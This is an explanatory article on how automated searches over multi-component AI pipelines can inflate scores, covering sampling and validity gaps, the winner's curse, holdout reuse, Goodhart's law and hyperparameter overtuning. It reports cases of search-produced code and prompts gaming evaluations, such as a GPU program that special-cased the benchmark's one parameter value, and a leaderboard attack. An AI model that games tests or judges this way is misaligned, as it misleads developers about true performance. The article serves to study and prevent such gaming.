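# Metric gaming by automated search over multi-component AI systems

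## Automated search over AI pipelines and the ways a score can mislead it

An AI pipeline is a system of several parts (prompts, trained models, tools, ordinary code) that together produce one output. Developers can tune a pipeline by hand, but many now use an automated search that generates versions of it, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring one. Metric gaming occurs when the score rises without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. This can happen because the winning version suits the particular test questions by luck, because a grading model overrates a certain style of answer, or because the scoring program has a bug.

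### A pipeline and its parts

*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 26 tuning methods, calls a pipeline a "compound AI system" and treats "language model pipeline" and "multi-agent system" as near-synonyms. The survey describes a pipeline as a directed graph. Each node performs one operation, such as calling a language model or searching documents, and each edge passes output from one node to the next under some condition. Some of the nodes' settings are numerical, such as a model's weights or how random its output is, and others are textual, such as a prompt.

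A company might build a pipeline to answer employees' questions from its internal documents. A retriever finds the five passages that best match the question. A language model then uses those passages to write an answer, following a fixed block of instructions called a prompt. A checker compares the answer with the passages and sends it back for another try if they do not support it. In this example, the language model is the inner model, meaning the trained model that the pipeline uses to perform its task.

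Every part of this system involves choices, and the choices interact. Retrieving ten passages instead of five may help with one prompt, but with another it may cause the model to miss the relevant sentence. This is the main reason to tune the whole pipeline together instead of part by part, but there are soon too many combinations for a person to try.

### One round of outer search

The outer search is the automated procedure that does the tuning. It needs an evaluator, which turns a candidate's output into a score. The evaluator can be a list of correct answers, a set of unit tests (small programs that check other code), a timer, or a model judge (a language model that grades the output). The search also needs a search set, the examples used to score and select candidates. Suppose the company uses 200 past questions as its search set and a model judge that marks each answer right or wrong.

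A round begins when a proposer writes a variant, perhaps one whose prompt asks the model to quote the passage it relies on. The variant answers the 200 questions, and the evaluator marks 74 percent of the answers correct. A selector compares that score with the best so far and keeps or drops the variant. An archive stores the surviving versions with their scores, often with a record of what went wrong on each question, and the proposer uses the archive to start the next round.

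*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a working search of this type. The program picks one version of the pipeline from its pool, runs it on a small batch of training examples, and gives a language model the transcript, the scores and any error messages. The language model then rewrites the prompt of one component, leaving all model weights unchanged. If the new version beats its parent on the same batch, it joins the pool and the program scores it on a second, larger set of examples. When the budget runs out, the program returns the version with the best average on the larger set.

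For a pipeline that answers questions in two retrieval steps, GEPA expanded a one-line prompt for the second step into several headed sections of instructions. Most of the new text was general advice, such as looking for what the first retrieval had missed, but it also included a worked example about the population of the Madeira archipelago. A rewrite like this can mix advice that helps with every future question and details that help with only one, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

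### What a search can change, and who proposes the changes

The simplest searches change hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes in advance, such as the number of passages to retrieve. Neural architecture search changes a neural network's layers and the connections between them. Other searches change prompts, as GEPA does, or the workflow code that joins the parts. A variant of the workflow might add a second checker or drop the retriever.

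In the most extreme case, a search edits the code of an AI agent, a program in which a language model uses tools over many steps. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran such a search for eight days, producing 99 rewrites of a research agent and accepting seven. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rewrites, and Gemini 3 Flash did the work inside each agent. Here, "inner model" refers to a model in either role, since either could introduce a trick that raises the score.

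The proposer doesn't have to be a language model. Random sampling works, and so does Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings and uses it to pick the next trial. Evolutionary methods copy, alter and recombine high-scoring configurations. *Agentic AutoRAG* (2026) lists examples of all of these for retrieval-based question answering, the task of the company's pipeline. It also cites a comparison in which about ten trials matched the accuracy of an exhaustive search, though there were only 162 configurations to search.

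*Agentic AutoRAG* points out that those older methods all reduce each trial to its score. A language model can also use the individual questions that failed and the reasons they failed. This improves its proposals, but also makes it much easier for the model to write a prompt or code that fits only those questions.

### The sampling gap and the validity gap

Two formal definitions of a search's goal differ slightly. Agrawal and colleagues define it as the highest expected score over a whole distribution of tasks, while Lee and colleagues define it as the highest average score over a finite set of examples. A program can compute only the finite average, so it maximizes that. Both definitions take the scoring rule as given, although the rule may be a poor measure of what the developers want.

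Three quantities keep these issues apart. Let *S* be a candidate's score on the search set. Let *E* be its expected score on fresh examples under the same evaluator, where "fresh" means new examples from the same source as the search set. Let *V* be its true value, its score on what the designers wanted, on the same scale. Then

$$S - V = (S - E) + (E - V).$$

The term *S − E* is the sampling gap, and *E − V* is the validity gap. The identity *S − V = (S − E) + (E − V)* holds for any candidate because *E* cancels. Overfitting here means gains that come from the sampling gap and vanish on fresh examples. An exploit is a feature of a candidate that raises the score through the validity gap.

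Here are invented figures for the company's pipeline, in percent of answers marked right (for *V*, percent of answers that really are right):

| | Starting version | Winning version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 200 questions (*S*) | 71 | 84 | +13 |
| Expected score on fresh questions, same judge (*E*) | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| True share of right answers (*V*) | 66 | 69 | +3 |
| Sampling gap (*S − E*) | 1 | 6 | +5 |
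| Validity gap (*E − V*) | 4 | 9 | +5 |

Suppose the winning prompt includes the names of a few documents that happen to matter for several of the 200 questions, which widens the sampling gap. Suppose it also includes instructions to write long, confident answers full of quotations. The judge tends to mark such answers right even when the quotations are irrelevant, and this widens the validity gap. Only 3 of the 13 points the search gained reflect real improvement.

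Changes in the judge's error from one version to the next matter more than its overall level. If the judge scored every version 4 points too high, the search would still pick the right winner. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses a judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, an offset that is constant for a given prompt, and an error that varies with the response. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the offset but not the varying error, and a search for the highest score will tend to find responses where that error is large and positive.

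Suppose the company then tests the winner on a held-out set of 2,000 questions that never influenced the search, and the same judge marks about 78 percent right. The developers correctly conclude that 6 points of the original 84 were luck, but they overestimate how much the pipeline has improved since the start. They put the improvement at 8 points, and 5 of those exist only because the judge scores the winning style more leniently. Testing on another 20,000 questions would not correct this, because it would make the estimate of *E* more precise without changing *V*.

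A panel of judges would not settle the matter by itself either. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Raising the assumed quality of some responses by an amount *h* and lowering every judge's assumed error on them by the same *h* leaves the scores unchanged. A response that earns top marks from five judges may be excellent, or it may have fooled all five. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measure, such as having employees who know the documents grade a few hundred answers by hand.

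*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a search procedure that guarantees, with a probability the user chooses, that every version it accepts is a real improvement on the underlying task distribution. This is a strong result about reusing one test set over many rounds. But the paper measures improvement by *V*, the expected score under the same metric, which is *E* here, so a prompt that raises its score by exploiting the biases of the company's judge would pass.

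Educational testing theory has long made the same division, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply it to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They distinguish the inference from a benchmark score to expected performance on new data from further inferences about the ability that the benchmark represents. The inference to new data depends on statistical conditions, including that the test data be independent of the model. An outer search always breaks that condition because it picks the pipeline by its score on the test data. They note that weaker conditions can suffice, but with wider error bounds. The further inferences need separate arguments, however large the sample is.

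In practice, the line between the gaps depends on what counts as a fresh example. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) used language models in an outer search for fast GPU programs, then tested the winners on configurations the search had never measured. Of the 53 wins, 16 failed to carry over. One winning program checked whether a parameter equalled 2, the only value in the search set, and ran specially tuned code if it did. It scored 8.14 times as high as the starting program, but was slower than that program when the parameter was 3.

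Gallego's formal model treats configurations as random draws from one population, so it counts the loss as a sampling gap. Yet the held-out configurations were deliberately unlike the measured ones. A developer who takes "fresh" to mean new data with the parameter still at 2 would find no sampling gap and would count the whole loss as a validity gap. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has a similar ambiguity. It subtracts the pass rate on hidden tests that combine features of a program from the pass rate on visible tests of single features. The difference is informative, but it mixes the two gaps because the hidden tests are a different kind of test from the visible ones.

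The decomposition identifies what to measure, but *V* can be hard to measure. Two employees may disagree about whether an answer is good enough, and for some tasks nobody can express what the designers want as a percentage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) proposes a related split into misspecification, measurement variability and amount of evidence, but only as a working hypothesis. It also warns that noise in the target can look like a failure of the proxy.

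### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers rely on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

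- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. The sampling gap is a case of this, with the luck of the 200 questions as the noise. But a judge's patternless errors have the same effect on the validity gap.
- **Extremal.** The measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range and stops tracking it at the extremes. Fuller answers may really be better up to 150 words, while the search pushes on to 600.
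- **Causal.** Someone acts on the measure, or on something correlated with it, in a way that does not move the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may go with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Padding then adds length and nothing else. The crudest form is direct manipulation of the measure: a teacher alters the grades, or a candidate program alters its own score.
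- **Adversarial.** A second agent, with goals of its own, exploits the measure that the first has chosen.

The sampling gap is regressional, while the validity gap can arise through any of the four variants. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, since one can estimate the noise and discount the score accordingly. It calls the extremal variant harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

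A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the list's regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use. The first objection has some merit here. Goodhart described a relationship that collapses under pressure, but in the regressional model higher scores still go with higher quality, though less than one for one.

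El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. Which one applies depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. The company in the example still made a true gain of 3 points. If the winner's true value had been 60, the company would have ended up worse off than before it began, even with the same score of 84.

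### An optimizer or a statistical error

Only the adversarial variant requires a second agent, and an outer search does not obviously contain one. Gallego did not instruct any model to game the test, and the search was a simple loop that kept whichever program scored higher. He also proves that a fixed mechanical rule that receives one yes-or-no comparison per round can inflate the measured score without changing expected performance, when programs can branch on features of the test cases. Such inflation therefore does not require intent. However, the model that wrote the special code for the value 2 described it in its notes as "the benchmark case", so knowledge of the test did enter the work at some point.

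When a whole pipeline games its metric, one observer may say that a new optimizer has emerged at the level of the system, because the pipeline and its search together optimize for the score even though no single part was built to do so. Another may call it a familiar statistical error, in which someone took the largest of many imperfect measurements and believed it.

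## Why the best of many measured scores is too high

Suppose the company from the earlier example builds 100 versions of its question-answering pipeline, and every version would answer exactly 70 percent of new questions correctly. The company tests them all on the same 200 questions and keeps the top scorer, whose score will average about 78 percent. The extra 8 points are luck, and the winner will score about 70 percent on new questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

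### The size of the winner's curse

Each score is an average of 200 right-or-wrong results, so its standard error, the amount luck typically moves it, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. Good and bad luck balance out over the possible draws of questions for a pipeline chosen in advance, but not for the top scorer, which was selected partly because it had good luck.

To see how the excess grows, take *k* candidates of equal true quality, with independent errors that follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ. The chance that one error exceeds *t*σ falls roughly as *e*^(−*t*²/2), so about *k* times that many candidates will exceed it. That number drops to one at *t* = √(2 ln *k*), which is roughly where the luckiest candidate sits. Hence

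$$\text{expected excess of the best score} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

The same expression is a strict ceiling. Call the expected largest error *M* and take any positive number λ. The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, and the largest of *k* positive terms is at most their sum, so

$$e^{\lambda M} \le k\,e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M \le \frac{\ln k}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

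The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln *k*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln *k*). The true excess lies below this ceiling, and well below it when *k* is small. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the exact multiple of σ as 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16, and warn that the approximation holds only for large *k*. For candidates that are all 70 percent accurate, the numbers work out as follows:

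| Candidates | Exact multiple of σ | √(2 ln *k*) | Excess with 200 questions | Excess with 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 3.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 5.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 8.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 10.5 points | 3.3 points |

With 2,000 questions, the best of the 100 pipelines would score near 72.6 percent. The size of the search set matters much more here than the number of candidates. With 200 questions, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 2.4 points to the excess, while going from 200 questions to 2,000 removes two thirds of it.

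Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true quality has standard deviation *s* across candidates, and the errors are independent, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is *s*²/(*s*² + σ²). Suppose *s* is also 3.2 points. The best of 100 would then score about 81.5 percent and have a true accuracy of nearly 76. The search has found a better pipeline and still overstates it by almost 6 points. (In hyperparameter search the chosen settings are sometimes worse than the defaults, a failure known as overtuning.)

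*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the winner's score with a different baseline, the performance on fresh data that the whole search would achieve on average if someone reran it from the start. That is the right comparison for choosing between two search methods. But a developer who already has a winning pipeline and wants to know how good it is needs the sampling gap of that one pipeline.

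### Candidates that share their luck

The 100 pipelines answer the same 200 questions, so their errors are not independent. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, every score drops. A simple model splits each candidate's error into a shared part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ², where ρ is the correlation between two candidates' errors. The shared part moves all the scores together and has no influence on which one wins. Only the individual part does, and its standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ), so

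$$\text{expected excess} \approx \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

With ρ = 0.75, the excess for the 100 pipelines halves, from about 8 points to 4. Hu and Tang used this error model to study language models that rewrite their own instructions. In their runs, the individual part made up 44 to 60 percent of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain over the current version. The winner's curse would then be 66 to 77 percent as large as it would be if the errors were independent.

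The reported score still includes the shared error. If the 200 questions drawn happen to be easy, all 100 scores rise together, and comparing the candidates will not reveal the error.

### Searches that learn from earlier scores

So far all 100 candidates existed before the scoring began. For a fixed list like this there is a simple guarantee that needs no normal curve and no independence between candidates. Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that one candidate's score on *n* random examples misses its expected score by more than ε at no more than 2*e*^(−2*n*ε²). The chance that any of *k* candidates misses by that much is at most the sum of the separate chances, a step called a union bound. Setting the sum equal to a tolerated failure rate δ gives

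$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 100 candidates, 200 questions and 95 percent confidence, this is 14.4 points. With 2,000 questions it is 4.6.

An outer search violates the condition that the list of candidates be fixed. Its second candidate depends on the score of the first, and that score depends on which questions the sample contains. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this situation, called adaptive data analysis. In Freedman's paradox, an older example, an analyst picks the variables that seem related to an outcome and then fits a regression to them on the same data. The fitted relationships appear statistically significant even when no real ones exist.

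*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that shows how much adaptivity can inflate a score. The attacker submits random lists of answers to *n* hidden yes-or-no questions and keeps every list that gets at least half of them right. The final submission answers each question by majority vote among the kept lists. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. After *k* submissions, the final score can exceed 50 percent by an amount that grows as √(*k*/*n*), whereas the best of *k* lists fixed in advance would gain only √(ln *k*/*n*). In the paper's simulation, the attacker's score looked impressive on the 4,000 labels that determined the leaderboard score but stayed at about 50 percent on 8,000 other labels.

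Dwork and colleagues recover a guarantee by counting how much the search could have learned. If all the feedback it received fits in *b* bits, it can have received at most 2^*b* different sets of feedback. Each leads to one particular final candidate, once the search's own random choices are fixed. That makes a finite list of possible outcomes, fixed before anyone draws the questions, and the union bound applies to the whole list:

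$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The list includes candidates that the search never built. They cost little, because the length of the list enters only through its logarithm.

For an ordinary search, *b* is still far too large for the bound to be useful. A score on 200 questions can take 201 values, so it carries at most 7.65 bits. After 100 rounds the total is about 765 bits, and the bound is about 115 points on a 100-point scale, so it guarantees nothing. With 2,000 questions the bound is about 44 points. Better methods exist, but Arora and Zhang (2021) point out in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that even the best general bound can become practically vacuous once the number of models tested reaches the square of the test set's size.

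Dwork and colleagues therefore limit the feedback an analyst gets from the holdout set. Their program, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, the program only confirms the training score. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. With a holdout set of *n* examples, it can answer a number of queries exponential in *n*, as long as the analyst overfits no more than about *n*² times.

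### The Ladder and its one-bit variant

Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies the same idea to a leaderboard. The organisers choose a margin in advance. When a submission beats the best score so far by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a margin of 2 points, the displayed score can rise at most about 50 times however many submissions there are, which limits the number of possible histories of displayed scores.

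For *k* submissions and *n* examples, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the displayed best score is at most of order (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). They also prove that no method can reduce the error below order √(ln *k*/*n*), even for candidates fixed in advance. The program gives no estimate for a submission that fails to improve on the best score so far.

Under the majority-vote attack, a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin kept the bias about as small as if the attacker had submitted only random guesses. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real machine learning competition on Kaggle, and the rankings barely changed. That competition had little overfitting to prevent, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm. A known weakness of the Ladder is that a participant can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds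 that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to a company that runs ten searches in parallel on one search set and pools their results.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the feedback to a single bit per query. They tested this on AI agents that train models and try to improve them. One run goes as follows:

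1. Before the run, the researchers fix a maximum number of queries *T* and a maximum number of improvements *K*.
2. The agent submits a candidate, and a program scores it on *n* validation examples without revealing the score.
3. If the candidate beats the best so far, it becomes the new best and the program replies "improved". Otherwise the reply is "not improved".
4. The agent uses the replies so far to design its next candidate.
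5. The run stops after *T* queries or *K* improvements, whichever comes first, and returns the best candidate.

The first candidate always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. To identify the candidate at the *j*-th improvement, one only needs to know where the other *j* − 1 improvements fell among the remaining *T* − 1 queries. There are

$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

possibilities. For each one, imagine running the agent on that string of replies, whatever the validation data would really have returned. The resulting candidate does not depend on the validation data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The real run must match one of these imagined runs, and a union bound over them gives

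$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},$$

where the δ*ⱼ* divide the total failure rate among the *K* possible improvements.

Suppose *n* = 5,000, *T* = 50, *K* = 7 and the total failure rate of 5 percent is split equally among the seven margins of error. The margin is 2.4 points either way at the first improvement, where *N*₁ = 1, and only 4.7 points at the seventh, where *N*₇ is about 14 million. All seven margins hold at once with 95 percent confidence. With 200 questions, however, the margin is 12 points at the first improvement and 23.5 at the seventh, too wide to be useful for most pipelines.

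Bertran and colleagues used a sharper inequality for right-or-wrong outcomes and obtained margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points on five classification tasks. The observed differences between validation and held-out accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points. The agents did about as well with one bit of feedback as with full scores.

The guarantee fails if the agent learns about the validation examples in any other way. A proposer that reads transcripts of the failed questions receives thousands of bits per round, and a language model may have seen the examples in its training data.

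Like the guarantee from Sun and colleagues, all of these bounds concern *E*, the expected score under the same evaluator, and none limits the validity gap. A Ladder with a 2-point margin can even favour exploits, because a trick that adds 10 points under the judge on every fresh question clears the margin, while a real improvement of 1 point does not.

### Why heavily reused test sets have held up

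Researchers tuned image classifiers against the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. The worst-case theory suggests that this should have ruined both as measures of progress. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this with new test sets, built using the original collection and labelling procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error alone could not explain drops this large, since it is about 1 point on the 10,000 new ImageNet images.

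Overfitting to the old test sets doesn't explain the accuracy drops well either. The newest models lost less than older ones, although they came after the most tuning and so should have lost the most, and the ranking hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while a much older type of model fell from 85.6 to 73.1. Each point gained on the old tests went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their pool. The argument rests on the trend across models because the effects of overfitting and harder images can't be separated for any single model.

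Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison because Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, whose scores entrants see during the contest, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically below 1 percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had an obvious cause, such as a public test set of only 90 examples in one competition and about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people in another.

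One reason is that researchers do not behave like attackers. Blum and Hardt note that analysts who only check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm by hand. Candidates also tend to resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that image classifiers make highly similar predictions, which reduces how much luck can affect which one scores best and keeps a test set reliable through more reuse. Similarity still leaves room for progress, since two models that agree on 85 percent of images can differ in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

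Arora and Zhang propose another reason, that successful models are easy to describe. They ask how much information an expert would need to rebuild the model if the expert knew nothing discovered after the test set was created. If 100 bits suffice, the union bound over all 100-bit descriptions bounds the overestimate at 8.5 points for 5,000 examples and 2.7 for 50,000, no matter how many models the researchers tried. Bertran and colleagues found support for this in experiments where a fresh agent could usually match a model's performance from a description of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). General advice in a prompt can be described briefly, while details that help with only one question, such as the population of Madeira in GEPA's rewritten prompt, make the description longer.

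These results are less reassuring for pipeline searches, which often use far smaller test sets. Hu and Tang ran loops in which a language model wrote four new versions of its instructions per round for up to 20 rounds. Each round, the loop kept the best new version if it beat the current one. With 16 selection examples, the final version's score on those examples exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out examples by 13 to 20 points. With 256 selection examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Picking the best of 80 independent candidates, each 70 percent accurate, would give a gap of roughly 28 points with 16 examples and 7 points with 256.

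Correlated errors probably account for some of the shortfall. Another likely cause is what Hu and Tang call lock-in, where a version that won by luck sets an inflated score for later versions to beat, much like the Ladder's margin. With 16 examples, versions that replaced an earlier winner overstated their gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in a model that assumes fresh examples each round. Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. Stricter acceptance rules also did not lead to better instructions. One rule required a version to win on half the examples and then beat the current version on the other half. With 16 examples, the instructions it produced scored 1.6 points lower on held-out accuracy than those from the simple keep-the-best loop, a difference small enough to be chance.

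## Overfitting the validation set in hyperparameter tuning

Hyperparameter tuning is the simplest kind of outer search. The search program picks a set of values, such as the depth and number of decision trees, trains a model with them and gets a score. The program uses no language model and cannot read or change the scoring code.

The program usually computes the score in one of two ways. In a holdout split, it trains the model on part of the data, often 80 percent, and scores it on the rest, which is the search set (called the validation set in this field). In five-fold cross-validation, it divides the data into five parts, trains five models, each with a different part left out, scores each model on its left-out part, and averages the scores.

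### Tuning past the point of improvement

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed that a search can overfit a cross-validation score. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points each. For each, an optimizer adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its four-fold cross-validation error. Because they knew the distribution behind the data, they could also compute the true error at every step. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling, while the true error fell for 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

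With 4,096 training points and settings tuned directly on the true error, this type of classifier misclassified 12.50 percent of cases. The best possible classifier would misclassify 12.38 percent, so the type of classifier was not the problem.

They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version has two settings, one of which controls how quickly the influence of a training example fades with distance. The flexible version has a separate distance setting for every input feature. It can reproduce the simple version by making these settings equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse, but it had a higher error on most of the datasets. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training examples, the flexible version had 14 settings to tune. Its error was 22.8 percent, against 16.7 percent for the simple version, even though its tuning score was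 better. The flexible version had a clearly lower error on an image dataset with 1,300 training examples.

Cawley and Talbot also measured how much tuning distorts published results. Some researchers tune once on all their data, then run cross-validation with the chosen settings fixed, so the settings have already been fitted to the examples that later serve as test data. Compared with tuning afresh inside each fold, this shortcut lowered the estimated error on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, even though there were only two settings to tune.

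A bias of 1 point can exceed the differences that researchers want to measure. On the breast cancer dataset, where the bias was 1.19 points, three competing classifiers were within about 0.2 points of each other under a sound protocol. Another common shortcut is to reuse the median settings from the first five random splits of a dataset. When Cawley and Talbot applied it to only one of the three classifiers, that classifier appeared significantly better than the other two, although a fair comparison showed no significant difference.

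### Overtuning and meta-overfitting

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give exact definitions for what goes wrong. Suppose a search tries configurations λ₁, λ₂ and so on. After *t* trials, the incumbent λ*ₜ is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Write val(λ) for a configuration's validation error and test(λ) for its true error on new data. Then

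$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'}),$$

$$\text{meta-overfitting}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \text{val}(\lambda^*_t).$$

Meta-overfitting is essentially the sampling gap of the current winner, measured in errors instead of correct answers. Overtuning is the loss from replacing an earlier incumbent that was truly better. Here is an invented run, in percent:

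| Incumbent | Validation error | True error | Meta-overfitting | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First configuration tried | 30 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Second incumbent | 26 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Third incumbent | 23 | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| Final incumbent | 21 | 28 | 7 | 3 |

Up to the third incumbent, the validation error is too low but still ranks the configurations correctly, so there is no overtuning. The last replacement raises the true error from 25 to 28, which is overtuning. Overtuning always requires some meta-overfitting, because if every validation error equalled the true error, each new incumbent would be a real improvement. But if the gap between validation and true error is the same for every configuration, it doesn't affect which one is chosen.

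To compare runs on different tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest true improvement that any incumbent made over the starting configuration. In the example this is 3/(31 − 25), or 0.5, so the run lost half of what it had gained. A value of 1 means the run lost the whole gain. Above 1, the final configuration is worse than the starting one, which they call severe overtuning.

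A search can have low overtuning and still perform poorly. One that tries a single configuration and stops has zero overtuning by definition. Schneider and colleagues give an example in which such a search ends at a true error of 35 percent, while a longer one overtunes by 2 percentage points but ends at 22 percent. They therefore also use test regret, the difference in true error between the chosen configuration and the best of all those tried, including any that never became the incumbent.

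### How often overtuning occurs

Schneider and colleagues applied these measures to seven published collections of tuning runs. The collections cover neural networks, tree-based methods and linear models on classification and regression tasks. Some runs had only about 30 configurations, while others had 62,208. All of the runs in this part of the analysis used random search or an existing list of configurations that the researchers could treat as a random search.

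About 60 percent of the runs showed no overtuning. In 70 percent, overtuning lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. But in about 10 percent, the search ended with a configuration that generalized worse than the default or the first one tried.

These percentages leave out about 38.5 percent of all runs. Schneider and colleagues excluded runs in which no incumbent improved on the start by at least 0.001 (on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1), because the relative measure becomes unreliable when the possible gain is close to zero. The severe cases they counted make up roughly 6 percent of all runs. But the excluded runs include those in which the first configuration was truly the best incumbent, and the search may have done harm in any of these too. The share of all tuning runs that leave the user worse off could therefore be well above 6 percent.

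Overtuning also varies greatly between collections. One set of neural networks on four regression tasks showed almost none, while two other collections showed it in more than half of their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15 percent. The measure itself has a small winner's curse, because Schneider and colleagues had to estimate true errors from finite test sets and compare the final incumbent with the lowest estimate. Some of the mildest cases may therefore be noise.

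### What makes it worse

One of the seven collections varied the conditions systematically, which allowed a regression analysis of 14,400 random-search runs. Each run tried 500 configurations on one of ten classification datasets. The table gives the regression coefficients as multipliers, assuming the logarithms are natural. The rows on HEBO and SMAC3, two Bayesian optimization programs, come from a separate analysis with 250 trials per run.

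| Change in conditions | Odds of any overtuning | Relative size when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of holdout | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five repeats of five-fold cross-validation instead of holdout | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| XGBoost instead of Elastic Net | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
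| CatBoost instead of Elastic Net | × 5.0 | × 14.8 |
| HEBO instead of random search | × 1.1 | × 0.74 |
| SMAC3 instead of random search | × 1.2 | × 0.77 |

More data and more thorough cross-validation help on both counts because they make the score less noisy. The choice of learner had the largest effect. Elastic Net is a linear model with little capacity to fit noise in the data, while XGBoost and CatBoost combine many decision trees. The ranking of learners differed in two of the other collections, where tree-based methods were fairly robust and neural networks overtuned more.

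The choice of metric also affects overtuning. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and log loss penalizes confident wrong predictions. Both produced overtuning more often than accuracy did, but in smaller amounts. Bayesian optimization showed the same pattern. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the method's statistical model may smooth over some of the noise in the scores.

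Longer searches also raised the odds of overtuning, but the effect levelled off before the end of the 500 trials. All of these estimates are exploratory. The regression assumes, for example, that extra data helps every learner by the same factor.

### Remedies and their costs

The most dependable remedy is to score each configuration on more train-validation splits, but this requires more training runs. For 500 configurations, a single holdout split requires 500 runs, five-fold cross-validation requires 2,500, and five-fold cross-validation repeated five times requires 12,500.

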